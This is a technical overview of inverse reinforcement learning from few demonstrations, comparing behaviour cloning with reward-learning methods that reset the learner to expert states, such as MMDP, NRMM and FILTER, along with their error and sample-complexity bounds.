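# Inverse reinforcement learning from few demonstrations when the environment cannot be reset to arbitrary states

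## Imitating an expert by learning a reward

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. The expert may be a person steering a robot by remote control, or an existing controller whose skill engineers want to transfer to another machine. Engineers use imitation learning when good behaviour is easier to demonstrate than to specify. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into two main approaches. Behaviour cloning copies the expert's actions directly. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first searches for a reward, a numerical score for behaviour, that separates the expert from the learner. It then trains the learner to earn that reward.

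Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward a designer has written and uses trial and error to find behaviour that earns it. IRL instead infers a reward from behaviour. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that economists and cognitive scientists often want the recovered reward for its own sake. In machine learning, the reward is more often a means of imitation.

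### States, actions and values

Suppose a simulated robot has to walk forward without falling, and we have recordings of a skilled controller making it do so. The robot's *state* at each step consists of its joint angles, its speeds, and the height and tilt of its torso. The *action* is the set of torques the motors apply at that step, and the simulator then computes the next state. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every state. One run from start to finish is an *episode*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*, H. Every episode starts in a state drawn from the simulator's starting distribution, which here means the robot is standing upright with small random variations in its pose.

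A *reward* r assigns a number to each pair of state and action. For example, it might give 1 for every step on which the robot is upright and moving forward, and 0 otherwise. J(π, r) is the total reward that a policy π earns on average over an episode. The *value* of a state is the average reward the policy will earn from that state to the end of the episode. The *advantage* of an action is how much that average changes if the robot takes the action first and then follows its policy. Suppose the robot is leaning, with 40 steps left, and its policy would earn 30 more points on average. If a longer stride now would raise that to 34, the stride has an advantage of 4. If locking the knee would make the robot fall after earning 10 points, that action has an advantage of −20.

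The last term is the *state-visitation distribution*, the share of time a policy spends in each state, averaged over many episodes. It matters because J(π, r) is H times the average reward over the states and actions the policy visits. Two policies can choose nearly the same action in every state the expert passes through and still have very different visitation distributions if one of them falls over early.

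### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

Behaviour cloning is ordinary supervised learning on the recordings, with the state as the input and the expert's action as the target. An engineer picks a model, usually a neural network, and adjusts its parameters until the torques it predicts are close to the recorded ones, for instance by minimising the mean squared difference. The robot does not have to move during training, which makes the method cheap and safe.

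The weakness appears when the robot starts to walk. Supervised learning assumes that the examples seen in use come from the same source as those seen in training, but a cloned policy's own actions affect which states it sees next. A slightly wrong torque leaves the torso tilted a little further than the expert's ever was. The recordings don't show what to do in that state, so the next torque is likely to be worse, and these compounding errors take the robot further from anything the expert did.

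A small calculation gives their size. Suppose the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε at each step while it is still among the expert's states, and assume the worst about the consequences: after the first wrong action the robot lies on the floor and earns nothing more. A mistake at step 1 then costs H steps of reward, a mistake at step 2 costs H − 1, and so on. The chance that the first mistake falls on any particular step is at most ε, so the expected loss is at most

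ε × (H + (H − 1) + … + 1) = εH(H + 1)/2,

which is of the order of εH². With H = 100 and ε = 0.01 this comes to 50.5 steps of lost reward. The exact figure is about 37, because the robot can only fall once. If mistakes did no lasting harm, the same error rate would cost a single step. The square shows most clearly when errors are rare: at ε = 0.001 the robot loses about 4.9 steps in an episode of 100 and about 18.8 in an episode of 200, so doubling the horizon nearly quadruples the loss.

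Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound of this kind for any task, with an extra cost of at most εH². For the numbers above, the bound is 100, the length of the entire episode, so it guarantees nothing. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to a sequence-prediction problem in which the expected number of mistakes grows as εH² when ε is small, so the rate is not an artefact of a loose proof. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps at an error rate of one percent. This is lower than 37 because the formula describes a process in which a second error can undo the first, which cannot happen once a robot has fallen.

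The performance difference lemma explains the factor of H². At each step of an expert episode, the advantage of the expert's action is the expected gain in return if the learner takes that action before continuing with its own policy, rather than using its own policy from that step on. The sum of these advantages equals, on average, the difference between the expert's return and the learner's. Each advantage is zero where the learner would have done the same thing and at most H where it would not. Since the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each of the H steps, the difference in expected return is at most εH².

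The earlier guarantee is pessimistic because it assumes that one disagreement can add H to the loss, although many stumbles are recoverable. Ross and colleagues show that the loss falls to uHε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes control immediately afterwards. For a stumble, u is a few steps, and for a fall it is close to H. But this better guarantee holds only if ε is the error rate on the states the learner visits, and the recordings contain the states the expert visited. Their algorithm, DAgger, runs the learner and has the expert label the states it reaches. This requires an expert who is available during training, so old recordings alone are not enough.

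The case against cloning has also weakened in recent years. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, cite a 2024 result by Foster and co-workers that the apparent gap between cloning and methods that query the expert disappears if the learner can accurately represent the expert's policy. But a robot with weaker motors or poorer sensors than its expert may have no policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour, which the literature calls misspecification. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, argue that it can discover which ones are serious only by acting in the environment.

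Imitation is also harder for walking robots because torques vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in constructed worst cases the loss can grow exponentially with the horizon, however easy the underlying prediction problem is, and that longer demonstrations do not help. Many cloned controllers still work, but a low prediction error on the recordings is weak evidence that a robot will stay upright.

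### Imitation as a game

IRL changes what counts as a good imitation. Instead of comparing actions one state at a time, it compares the total reward of the expert with that of the learner over whole episodes. The true reward is unknown, so IRL guards against every reward in some chosen class. In symbols, it looks for the solution of

min over policies π, max over rewards r, of J(expert, r) − J(π, r).

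One player picks a reward from a class to maximize the gap between the expert's performance and the learner's, and the other picks the learner's policy to minimize that gap. If the class contains the true reward, the gap under the true reward is no larger than the largest gap over the class. A policy that makes the largest gap small therefore performs nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, even if that reward is never identified.

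Recordings of an expert cannot by themselves identify the expert's reward. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Gammelli and colleagues explain how an early method, apprenticeship learning, avoids this problem. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as forward speed, torso height and effort, with a weight vector of length at most 1. If the expert's and learner's feature totals over an episode lie within a distance δ of each other, their total rewards differ by at most δ for any such weights. The learner can therefore perform about as well as the expert by matching these totals, without knowing the true weights. This guarantee depends on the features including everything that matters to the true reward. If torso tilt matters but is missing, the learner can match every total and still walk badly.

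IRL algorithms solve the game iteratively. Each iteration of the *outer loop* updates the reward, and an *inner loop* within it trains the policy on the current reward. One outer iteration for the walking robot goes as follows.

The current policy first runs for several episodes from the normal start, and the program records the resulting states and actions. Early in training, most of these recordings show a robot falling over.

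The program then updates the reward to score expert pairs higher and learner pairs lower, in effect training a classifier to tell the two apart. Since the learners that topple spend much of their time with the torso near the ground and the expert never does, the new reward will probably penalise a low torso.

Reinforcement learning then retrains the policy on the new reward, as the robot tries actions and shifts towards those that score well. The robot may learn to stand still because that keeps its torso high. In that case, the classifier will find a new difference between the piles in the next outer iteration, because the expert moves forward and the learner does not, and the updated reward will favour speed. The process continues until the classifier can barely tell the piles apart. The program then keeps the policy that did best on a validation measure.

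In the *dual* form of the algorithm, the reward changes in small steps that take past rounds into account, while the inner loop trains the policy fully against each new reward. In the *primal* form, the policy changes slowly instead, for instance by training on the average of all rewards so far, and each round uses the reward that best separates the expert from the latest policy.

### What interaction buys and what it costs

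Unlike cloning, this procedure uses the learner's own episodes. When the robot falls, the fall and everything after it are added to the learner's data, and the reward update can use them. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) show that if the players reach a solution with an error of ε per step, the learner's loss is of the order of εH, while the loss for methods that use only the expert's recordings can be of the order of εH².

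Their proof uses a task with a cliff. In the robot's version, the policy is perfect except at the first step, where with probability 0.01 it makes a mistake that puts the robot on the floor for all 100 steps. The expected loss is one step of reward. Behaviour cloning measures the policy's error on the expert's states, where it is 0.01 at one step and zero at the other 99, for an average of 0.0001. IRL evaluates the policy on the learner's own episodes, in which the robot spends one percent of its time on the floor, so a reward that penalises lying down gives a difference of 0.01 per step. Both measurements are consistent with the one lost step, since 0.0001 × 100² = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1, but the cloning error is a hundred times smaller, so an engineer monitoring it would have less warning of the problem.

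Despite the linear bound, IRL's error can still grow with the square of the horizon H. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that without further assumptions no algorithm can avoid the factor H², even if the learner may query the expert during training. The two results are compatible because the linear bound takes the error in the game as given, whereas the quadratic one includes the sampling error that any learner faces with a limited number of demonstrations.

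A second possible benefit of interaction is that the learner can use a smaller model. Viano and colleagues find that a learner that can query the expert in the states it visits needs only a model that can represent the expert's value function, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. They also find that no method working from recordings alone can match this in general. These findings do not carry over directly to IRL, where the learner acts in the environment but never consults the expert.

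The main drawback of IRL is its inner loop. In both the primal and dual forms, IRL solves a full reinforcement learning problem in every outer iteration, whereas behaviour cloning solves only one prediction problem. Much of the early effort goes into optimising rewards that the next update will replace. If the inner loop took 1,000 episodes and the outer loop 100 iterations, a robot learning to walk would need 100,000 attempts. For some problems, a fast planner can compute good behaviour from a known model of the environment, and Swamy and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the inner loop is then efficient. Without such a planner, the learner has to explore, and in the worst case the number of interactions it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, a reward for a fluent mid-stride posture is of little use to a robot that has never stayed upright long enough to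 reach one. The same paper's remedy is to start the learner in states taken from the demonstrations.

That remedy requires two things that many real projects lack. The first is enough expert pairs to give a fair picture of where the expert goes, and a handful of demonstrations may contain only a few short stretches of walking. The second is an *arbitrary reset*, the ability to place the learner in any chosen state. A simulator can often do this by overwriting a few variables, but no one can set a physical robot down in mid-stride with every joint moving at the recorded speed. The robot's learner therefore has only *start-state access*, which means that each episode begins at the normal start and the robot must reach every later state through its own actions.

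## Resetting the learner to the expert's states

How much a learner has to explore depends on where its episodes may begin. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, define the main possibilities. The least restrictive is the arbitrary reset, which theorists call a generative model or a global simulator. The learner chooses any state and action, and the environment returns a reward and a next state. The learner can choose a state that no one has visited, such as the walking robot balanced on one heel at full speed, and it can query the same state repeatedly.

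A weaker form of access lets the learner return only to recorded states. With a *local simulator*, the program saves the simulator's variables as it runs and can reload any state the learner has already reached. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024), in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, cite Go-Explore, an algorithm that used such checkpoints on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards. It beat the best agents trained without checkpoints by a wide margin. The learner can also draw its starting states from a fixed collection recorded by someone else. If those states come from the demonstrations, this is an expert reset. It works only if the demonstrations record the full state. A file with joint angles but no speeds is not enough to put even a simulated robot back in mid-stride.

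With start-state access, the learner has to travel to every state in which it practises. *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards* (2026) gives the number of steps needed in the simplest case, where the same actions always lead to the same state: reaching a state h steps from the start takes h steps. Trying one action at each of 50 steps takes 50 interactions with arbitrary resets and 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 without them. If outcomes are partly random, as when a robot's foot slips, the learner may not reach the state at all. A policy cloned from the demonstrations could take the learner there, but it may make errors on the way.

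A learner with start-state access can still return to the start without having to learn how. In *reset-free* learning, it must learn this too. For example, a robot that falls has to learn to get up and walk back by itself.

Most simulators offer every kind of access, but physical robots do not. A laboratory robot has start-state access as long as someone is willing to return it to its starting position, and a robot working alone is closer to the reset-free case. Engineers with an accurate simulator can avoid the problem by training there, since the finished policy does not need resets. The problem remains for robots whose contacts and loads no simulator reproduces well.

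### One reward in a large tree

Swamy and colleagues use a tree to show how much harder IRL can be when episodes can begin only at the start state, which here is the root. At each step the learner takes one of |A| actions, each leading down a different branch, and after H steps it reaches one of |A|^H leaves. The expert always takes the leftmost branch. Each reward function in the class is 1 at a single leaf and 0 everywhere else, with one function for each leaf.

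In the dual form of IRL, the inner loop receives one of these rewards and has to find the leaf that gives it. Nothing before the leaf distinguishes a good branch from a bad one, so in the worst case the learner must visit every leaf. In the primal form, the inner loop trains on the average of all past rewards, so several leaves may give reward. The learner still has to visit every leaf, because the outer loop may have chosen one more often than the others, giving it a higher average reward. In both forms, finding a policy that gets more than half the expert's reward takes on the order of |A|^H interactions. With two actions and 50 steps, the tree has about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ leaves, and a simulator running a million episodes per second would need 36 years to visit them all.

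Suppose the learner can start from states in the demonstration, and the current reward function gives a reward at the expert's leaf. The learner first starts at the last fork on the expert's path, where trying each branch once shows which one leads to the reward. It then starts one fork earlier and tries both branches there. The expert's branch takes it to the last fork, where it has already learned which branch to take. Repeating this for all 50 forks on the expert's path takes 100 short episodes, two per fork.

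The tree is an extreme case, built to isolate how much exploration a learner needs. Cloning would solve it immediately, because the demonstration shows the correct branch at every fork. The rewards that IRL learns for a walking robot are also usually less sparse, so a robot that stays up slightly longer will often score slightly better. Expert resets may therefore reduce exploration much less for a robot than they do in the tree.

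### Working backwards from the last step

The backward search in the tree is a simple case of Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which Bagnell, Kakade, Schneider and Ng published in 2003 for ordinary reinforcement learning. PSDP needs a reward and a reset distribution, and trains a separate policy for each step of the episode.

The program begins at step H, the last step of the episode. It places the learner in states that the reset distribution supplies for that step and picks the policy whose actions earn the most immediate reward. It then freezes this policy and moves to step H − 1, where the learner tries an action, the frozen policy takes the last step, and the program picks the policy with the highest total reward over both steps. At step H − 2, two frozen policies finish the episode, and so on back to the start. Since the later policies are fixed, each stage only has to find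 the best action in each state for the current step. A walking robot, for example, would learn its final footfall first and then the one before it. It would learn to set off from standing last, after it had learned all the steps that follow.

Swamy and colleagues turn PSDP into an imitation algorithm called Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming (MMDP). Its reset distribution is the distribution of states the expert visits at each step. Since no reward is given, each stage solves a small version of the imitation game. At step t, the algorithm resets the learner to an expert state, has it take a random action, and lets the policies for the later steps finish the episode. After many such episodes, it compares the total reward from the expert's action at step t with that from the learner's, with the later policies following in both cases. It chooses the policy that minimizes this gap under the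 reward function in the class that makes the gap largest.

Because the actions are random, the program can evaluate every candidate policy on the same batch of episodes. For each policy, it keeps the episodes in which the random action matches the policy's choice and multiplies their weight by |A| to make up for those it discards.

A standard result on averages gives the number of episodes. The weighted totals have a range of about H|A|, and estimating an average of such quantities to within ε takes on the order of (H|A|)²/ε² episodes. A logarithm enters because the estimate has to be accurate for every pair of policy and reward at once. Since an episode lasts up to H steps, one stage of MMDP needs at most on the order of

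H³|A|²/ε² × log(|Π||R|/δ)

interactions, where |Π| and |R| are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards and δ is the accepted chance of failure. All H stages together need H times as many. The table compares this total with the number of leaves in the tree for two actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, leaving out constant factors.

| Horizon | Leaves in the tree | MMDP bound before the logarithm | MMDP bound with the logarithm |
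|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10⁹ |
| 35 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 6.0 × 10⁸ | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹¹ |

At 50 steps the bound is thousands of times smaller than the number of leaves, even with the logarithm included. At 20 steps the bound shows no saving, because visiting every leaf would take fewer interactions. MMDP may need far fewer interactions than its bound.

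### Errors still compound

The ε in this bound is the error at a single stage, and the learner's final loss can be much larger. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the error averages ε̄ across stages, the learner can fall short of the expert by up to ε̄H². They also show that the shortfall reaches this rate in their earlier cliff task.

With ε̄ = 0.1 and H = 50, the limit on the loss is 250. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so two policies can differ by at most 100 over 50 steps, and the 2.5 × 10⁹ interactions in the table therefore guarantee nothing about final performance. Coming within half a point of the expert, the standard in the tree example, requires ε̄ = 0.0002. The bound then rises to about 6 × 10¹⁴ interactions without the logarithm and 4.5 × 10¹⁶ with it, and the latter exceeds the number of leaves. Part of this appears to be slack in the proof, which multiplies an error already divided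 by H by the full range of an episode's reward. Correcting this would reduce the bound by a factor of 2,500, to about one-sixtieth of the number of leaves. The advantage is exponential for long horizons, but at 50 steps its size depends heavily on the accuracy required.

In the worst case, then, MMDP's loss grows as fast with the horizon as cloning's, even though cloning needs no interaction. MMDP does better when the learner can recover from its later mistakes. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of three rows, where the learner can move up, move down or stay in its row at each step. The learner earns a point for every step in the top two rows, and the expert always stays in the middle row.

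Suppose H = 50 and training has already fixed every policy except the first. The policy for step 2 moves down with probability 0.1, and all later ones stay in their row. Cloning produces a first policy that stays in the middle row, as the expert does. The learner may then slip to the bottom row at step 2 and stay there for the remaining 49 steps, so it loses 4.9 points on average. MMDP evaluates each first move with the later policies in place, and moving up scores better because the same slip then takes the learner only to the middle row, without losing any points.

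This works as long as each reward in the class is the same in the top two rows. If the class contains a reward for staying in the middle row, moving up creates a gap between the learner and the expert under that reward, so a learner that guards against the worst case has a reason to stay there. MMDP has no such advantage on the cliff, where there is no safer first move.

### One policy and two kinds of start

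MMDP trains a separate policy for every step, which is impractical for a task of 1,000 steps. Swamy and colleagues therefore propose a second algorithm, No-Regret Moment Matching (NRMM), which trains a single policy. In each outer iteration, the program picks a time at random and resets the learner to a state the expert visited at that time. The learner takes a random action, the current policy finishes the episode, and the program stores the state, the action and the total reward that followed. It then trains the next policy on all stored episodes to prefer the actions with the highest totals, so that one new reward cannot undo everything the policy has learned. Each iteration has the same interaction bound as a stage of MMDP, but the number of iterations depends on the task.

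The reward update in NRMM still uses whole episodes from the normal start. Comparing only the part of each episode after a reset would be noisier, because each comparison adds up many random rewards. If rewards at different steps vary independently and H = 50, the variance with whole episodes is 100 times that of a single step, and with partial episodes it is 2,450 times.

Expert resets raise a difficulty for the dual form of IRL, because the reward in its inner loop may be highest for behaviour very unlike the expert's. In the tree, the only reward might be at the rightmost leaf, which a learner practising on the left side will hardly ever find. Swamy and colleagues prove that the inner loop only has to do about as well as the expert under each reward, and in this example the expert gets no reward either. If the learner does about as well as the expert under every reward the outer loop produces,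 the average of its policies also does about as well under the true reward, within an error that can again grow as H².

The loss is quadratic because expert resets weaken the training signal for the most damaging mistake. In the cliff example, the robot has a one-percent chance of falling at the first of 100 steps, so from the normal start it loses an average of one step of reward per episode. When expert resets are spread evenly over the 100 steps, only one practice episode in 100 begins at the first step, so the average loss in practice is 0.01 steps, a hundred times smaller than it should be.

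FILTER (Fast Inverted Loop Training via Expert Resets) starts the learner in an expert state with probability α and from the normal start otherwise. Setting α = 1 gives NRMM, and α = 0 is in effect ordinary IRL, with its exploration problem. With α between 0 and 1, the robot practises its gait from mid-stride and also practises reaching that gait from standing. The loss bound for FILTER is the smaller of H² times the error on the expert's states and H times the error from the normal start. This bound is weaker than it looks, because mixed practice is not guaranteed to make either error small. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that they could not prove a stronger guarantee, since good performance on a mixture of starts implies little about performance on each kind.

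Their experiments, published in 2023, used five simulated tasks. Three involved walking or running robots (Walker, Hopper and HalfCheetah), and two were versions of a large maze that a four-legged "ant" has to cross. They supplied 25 demonstrations for each of the three robots, enough to rule out a shortage of data. Cloning alone matches the expert under those conditions, so they made the tasks harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one, which never happened in the demonstrations. They compared FILTER with cloning and with MM, a strengthened version of ordinary IRL that starts every episode from the task's usual starting states.

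FILTER found strong policies with significantly fewer interactions than MM on four of the five tasks, over ten runs of each. An equal mix of starts worked better than expert resets alone on the three robots, but expert resets alone worked best in the mazes. Swamy and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a walking robot has to learn to accelerate into the expert's gait, while the main difficulty in a maze is finding the way.

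These results support expert resets in a simulator with plentiful demonstrations, which is the easiest setting for them. In the mazes, both FILTER and MM started from a policy pre-trained by cloning and kept a cloning term during training, so cloning contributed to their scores but not to the difference between them. The interaction counts omit the full episodes run for reward updates, which take up to 4,000 steps for every 5,000 of practice, but MM needs the same number. The implementation trains on every state after a reset, whereas the theory uses only the first. This worked better in practice but could weaken the guarantee by a factor of H. The comparison left out MMDP because it would have needed up to 1,000 policies per task.

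### When resets are not enough

The guarantees for MMDP and NRMM assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. Without some restriction on the policies, even arbitrary resets cannot prevent an exponential search. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, start from a 2016 result by Krishnamurthy and co-workers. For some policy classes, finding a policy within ε of the best one requires on the order of 1/ε² samples times the smallest of three numbers: the number of action sequences (|A|^H), the number of policies, and the number of state-action pairs. A robot controlled by a neural network has a long horizon and vast numbers of possible policies and states, so even the smallest of the three is too large to be practical.

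Jia and colleagues then identify which policy classes are hard to search. They define the *spanning capacity* of a class as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of any deterministic environment. If only one of these pairs gives a reward, the learner has to check them one by one, even if it can start anywhere. The capacity is 2⁵⁰ for the class of all policies on the tree with two actions and 50 steps, but 51 for a class in which each policy departs from a default action in only one state. With arbitrary resets, the number of interactions a learner needs is proportional to the capacity, apart from factors for the horizon, the accuracy and the logarithm of the number of policies.

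Espinosa-Dice and colleagues apply this kind of lower bound to imitation and let the learner consult an expert. For any C up to 2^H, there are environments with two actions and a class of C policies, not including the expert's, in which the learner needs on the order of C queries to get within 1/4 of the best result. Each query can go to the environment, which the learner can reset to any state, or to the expert, who reports how much reward to expect if the expert takes over after a given action. These reports are of limited use to a learner that cannot behave like the expert.

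Resets still help in this general setting. Jia and colleagues construct an environment made of an enormous number of combination locks, each of which gives a reward only after a correct sequence of actions. A learner with start-state access almost never encounters the same lock twice, and for some policy classes it needs a number of episodes exponential in H. Arbitrary resets let the learner return to the same lock until it has learned something from it, and it needs far fewer episodes for the same classes.

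Newer work distinguishes being able to start anywhere from knowing where to start. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that a learner with arbitrary resets may need exponentially many queries even when a good reset distribution exists and the policy class satisfies the strongest conditions a theorist could ask for. In their example, each useful state appears in 2^H different forms and each useless one in 2^(2H), so a learner that picks states without guidance almost always picks useless ones. Demonstrations provide that guidance, which may be why expert resets can achieve so much with so little control over the simulator, since the learner only has to reload states from a list.

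A learner can also replace some of this guidance with a class of candidate value functions. Mhammedi and colleagues assume that one of these functions gives the true value of every action under optimal behaviour. The learner can then learn efficiently in a broad family of environments just by reloading states it has already visited. Reloading lets it repeat an action many times from the same state and average the outcomes. Their most general algorithm, SimGolf, needs few episodes but too much computation to be practical. A second algorithm, RVFS, is computationally efficient under stronger assumptions.

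A good reset distribution does not guarantee that PSDP succeeds either. The classic guarantee also requires *policy completeness*: for every policy in the class and every step, the class must contain the policy that takes the best action in each state at that step, assuming the original policy is followed afterwards. A more natural requirement is only that the class contain the optimal policy. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that PSDP can then fail in a two-step task, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the resources it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

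*The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) extends the negative result from PSDP to every algorithm of a broad type. In Li's construction, the reset distribution supplies each state at least a quarter as often as any policy could visit it, yet learning still takes exponentially many episodes. Under a stricter coverage condition, the exponent falls from H to √H. An algorithm achieves this by training blocks of √H steps at a time. With H = 49, errors multiply across 6 boundaries between blocks instead of 48 between steps, but the algorithm has to try random sequences of seven actions within each block. Li only sketches the proofs of the lower bounds and reports that he obtained the results with the language model GPT 5.6 Pro, so the results call for some caution.

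The two-step failure and Li's exponential example both rely on resets to states that the optimal policy never visits. Li's resets mix good states with several other types that look the same to the learner, and the rewards from the other types mask the effect of the right action. If the resets supplied only the good states, as an optimal expert's demonstrations would, PSDP could solve the task by working backwards from the last step with a few tries per step, because the right action would lead to a reward of 1/2 and the wrong one to no reward.

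The same reasoning applies to MMDP. If the resets follow the expert's distribution exactly and the learner can represent the expert's policy, copying the expert leaves no gap at any stage, so policy completeness is unnecessary. This guarantee no longer holds if states from other sources are added, although adding them may still be worthwhile when the learner cannot represent the expert's policy. A handful of recorded episodes also only approximates the expert's distribution.

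## What a small set of demonstrations can support

The guarantees for expert resets assume that the expert's state distribution is known. Swamy and colleagues left the problem of limited demonstrations to separate work, but a team with only a few seconds of recorded walking has to deal with it. How useful such short recordings are depends on what the program uses them for.

In the outer loop, the program averages a candidate reward over the expert's recorded state-action pairs and compares the result with the learner's average. The same demonstrations can also train a cloned policy, which can serve as the learner's first policy or bring the learner to the states where it should practise.

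A shortage of recordings can hurt the cloned policy more than the comparison, because the comparison needs only averages. If the reward is a weighted sum of ten features, such as forward speed and torso height, the comparison needs ten averages from the expert, and a few hundred independent pairs may be enough to estimate each to within a few percent. The cloned policy, however, has to choose a suitable action in every state it reaches. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) runs tests on Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, where the policy has to turn each state, described by 17 numbers, into six torques.

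Data on the learner need not be scarce either, because the program can run as many of the learner's episodes as the comparison needs.

The comparison keeps this advantage only if the choice of rewards is limited. An unrestricted reward could give 1 to each recorded pair and 0 to everything else. Since joint angles never repeat exactly, the expert would score 0 on its next walk, and the comparison would be useless.

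### The sampling error of the reward comparison

Take one reward with values between 0 and 1, and let N be the number of recorded pairs. If the pairs are independent draws from the expert's state-visitation distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that their average reward is off by more than t:

P(|recorded average − true average| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²).

The outer loop may choose any reward in the class R, so the estimate has to hold for all |R| of them at once. The chance that at least one is off by more than t is at most the sum of the separate chances, 2|R| exp(−2Nt²). Setting this equal to δ, the accepted chance of failure, and solving for t gives

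t = √(ln(2|R|/δ) / (2N)).

This is an error per step, so over an episode it can hide a loss of Ht. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues use a simpler and slightly larger expression in the loss bound for their own IRL algorithm:

H√(ln(|R|/δ) / N).

More practice does not reduce this term, and neither does having fewer states or policies, because the learner's average is the same on both sides of the calculation and cancels. The table sets the logarithm to 10, which corresponds to about 1,100 rewards and a five percent chance of failure. The first three rows use the amounts of data that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues used for a simulated Ant, Humanoid and Hopper.

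| Expert pairs (N) | Loss the bound permits, as a share of H | Steps of reward if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.45 | 447 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 316 |
| 600 | 0.13 | 129 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 |

Halving the permitted loss takes four times as many pairs. The loss can also reach 2Ht, or 0.65H for 50 pairs with the exact constants, because the error can count twice. Even a perfect copy of the expert may differ from the recordings by t per step under some reward, so the best fit to the recordings may differ from them by t in the opposite direction.

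The bound is loose for several reasons. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible reward, which is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. If the expert earns the reward on 95 percent of steps, the typical error is less than half as large as in that worst case. The bound also counts each reward's chance of failure separately, although similar rewards tend to fail together. *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which the learner sometimes came very close to the expert even when the recordings gave a poor estimate of the expert's distribution.

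But the bound also rests on assumptions that make small datasets look better than they are, including one about the size of the reward class. A network with 65,000 32-bit weights can represent so many rewards that the natural logarithm of their number is about 1.4 million, and the bound stays above H until N exceeds that. This count exaggerates the problem, since most settings of the weights give nearly the same reward as some other setting. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues penalise steep gradients in the reward network to stabilise training, which should also discourage rewards that single out individual recorded pairs.

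In principle, a much smaller class of rewards is enough. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe an algorithm, STILE, that uses one test function for each pair of policies, the one that best separates them. A million policies need at most 10¹² tests, and the natural logarithm of 10¹² is only about 28. STILE works even if the learner cannot represent the expert's policy, and its loss grows only linearly with the effective horizon. But it requires comparing every pair of policies and knowing exactly which states each policy visits, so it is not practical for neural networks.

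The other doubtful assumption is that the pairs are independent. A robot's posture at one step nearly determines its posture at the next, so consecutive pairs from one partial episode contain much of the same information. If the correlation between rewards k steps apart is 0.9^k, then 50 consecutive pairs provide about as much information as three independent ones, and the bound for three pairs is larger than H. Foster and colleagues similarly note that in cloning, longer demonstrations contain more pairs but need not reduce the prediction error, because the pairs within a demonstration depend on one another.

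A recording that stops after 50 of 1,000 steps also leaves out most of the task. More recordings of the same 50 steps would make the average more precise, but it would represent the whole episode only if the rest of the task resembled the beginning.

### How many complete demonstrations each method needs

Most of the theory counts complete demonstrations instead of pairs, so from here on N is the number of complete demonstrations. The theory also usually assumes a finite number of states, |S|, and allows a different policy at each step.

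The bound for cloning comes from the states that appear in no demonstration. At any step, the probability that the expert would be in such a state is at most of order |S|/N. The clone has to guess there, and a wrong guess can reduce the total reward by up to H. Summing over H steps gives an expected loss of order |S|H²/N. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that cloning a deterministic expert achieves this rate, which matches the worst-case limit even for methods that query the expert. In the worst-case example, a learner in an unfamiliar state has no information about the expert's action or where any action leads.

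Questioning the expert does help when mistakes are recoverable. Foster and colleagues cite work by Rajaraman and colleagues (2020, 2021), which found that the loss then grows as uH instead of H², as in DAgger's guarantee, where H is the horizon and u is the loss from a single mistake. If a mistake sets the learner back three steps and the horizon is 1,000, this reduces the bound by a factor of more than 300.

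An IRL learner cannot query the expert, but it can practise in the environment. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*, show that IRL's loss is at most of the order of H√(|S|/N), and that the dependence on the horizon H and the number of demonstrations N is unavoidable for the standard method. Compared with the bound for cloning, this one grows more slowly with H but also shrinks more slowly with N, only as 1/√N.

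Two small tasks illustrate the difference between behavioral cloning and IRL. In one, the expert's action always leads to a random state from a large set, and a small dataset leaves out some of those states. A clone that lands in a missing state has no demonstrated action to copy. An IRL learner finds that the expert's usual action tends to lead back to recorded states, so it takes that action.

The other task has only two states, and the expert's action leads to each with equal probability. The learner then stays where it landed, and only the first state gives a reward. A clone copies the action and loses nothing. IRL tries to match the recorded frequencies, which are rarely exactly even, so a small sample can hurt it. If 55 of 100 demonstrations end in the second state, the learner may choose a worse action to end up there 55 percent of the time. With 49 steps still to go, it then loses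 about 2.5 points of reward on average.

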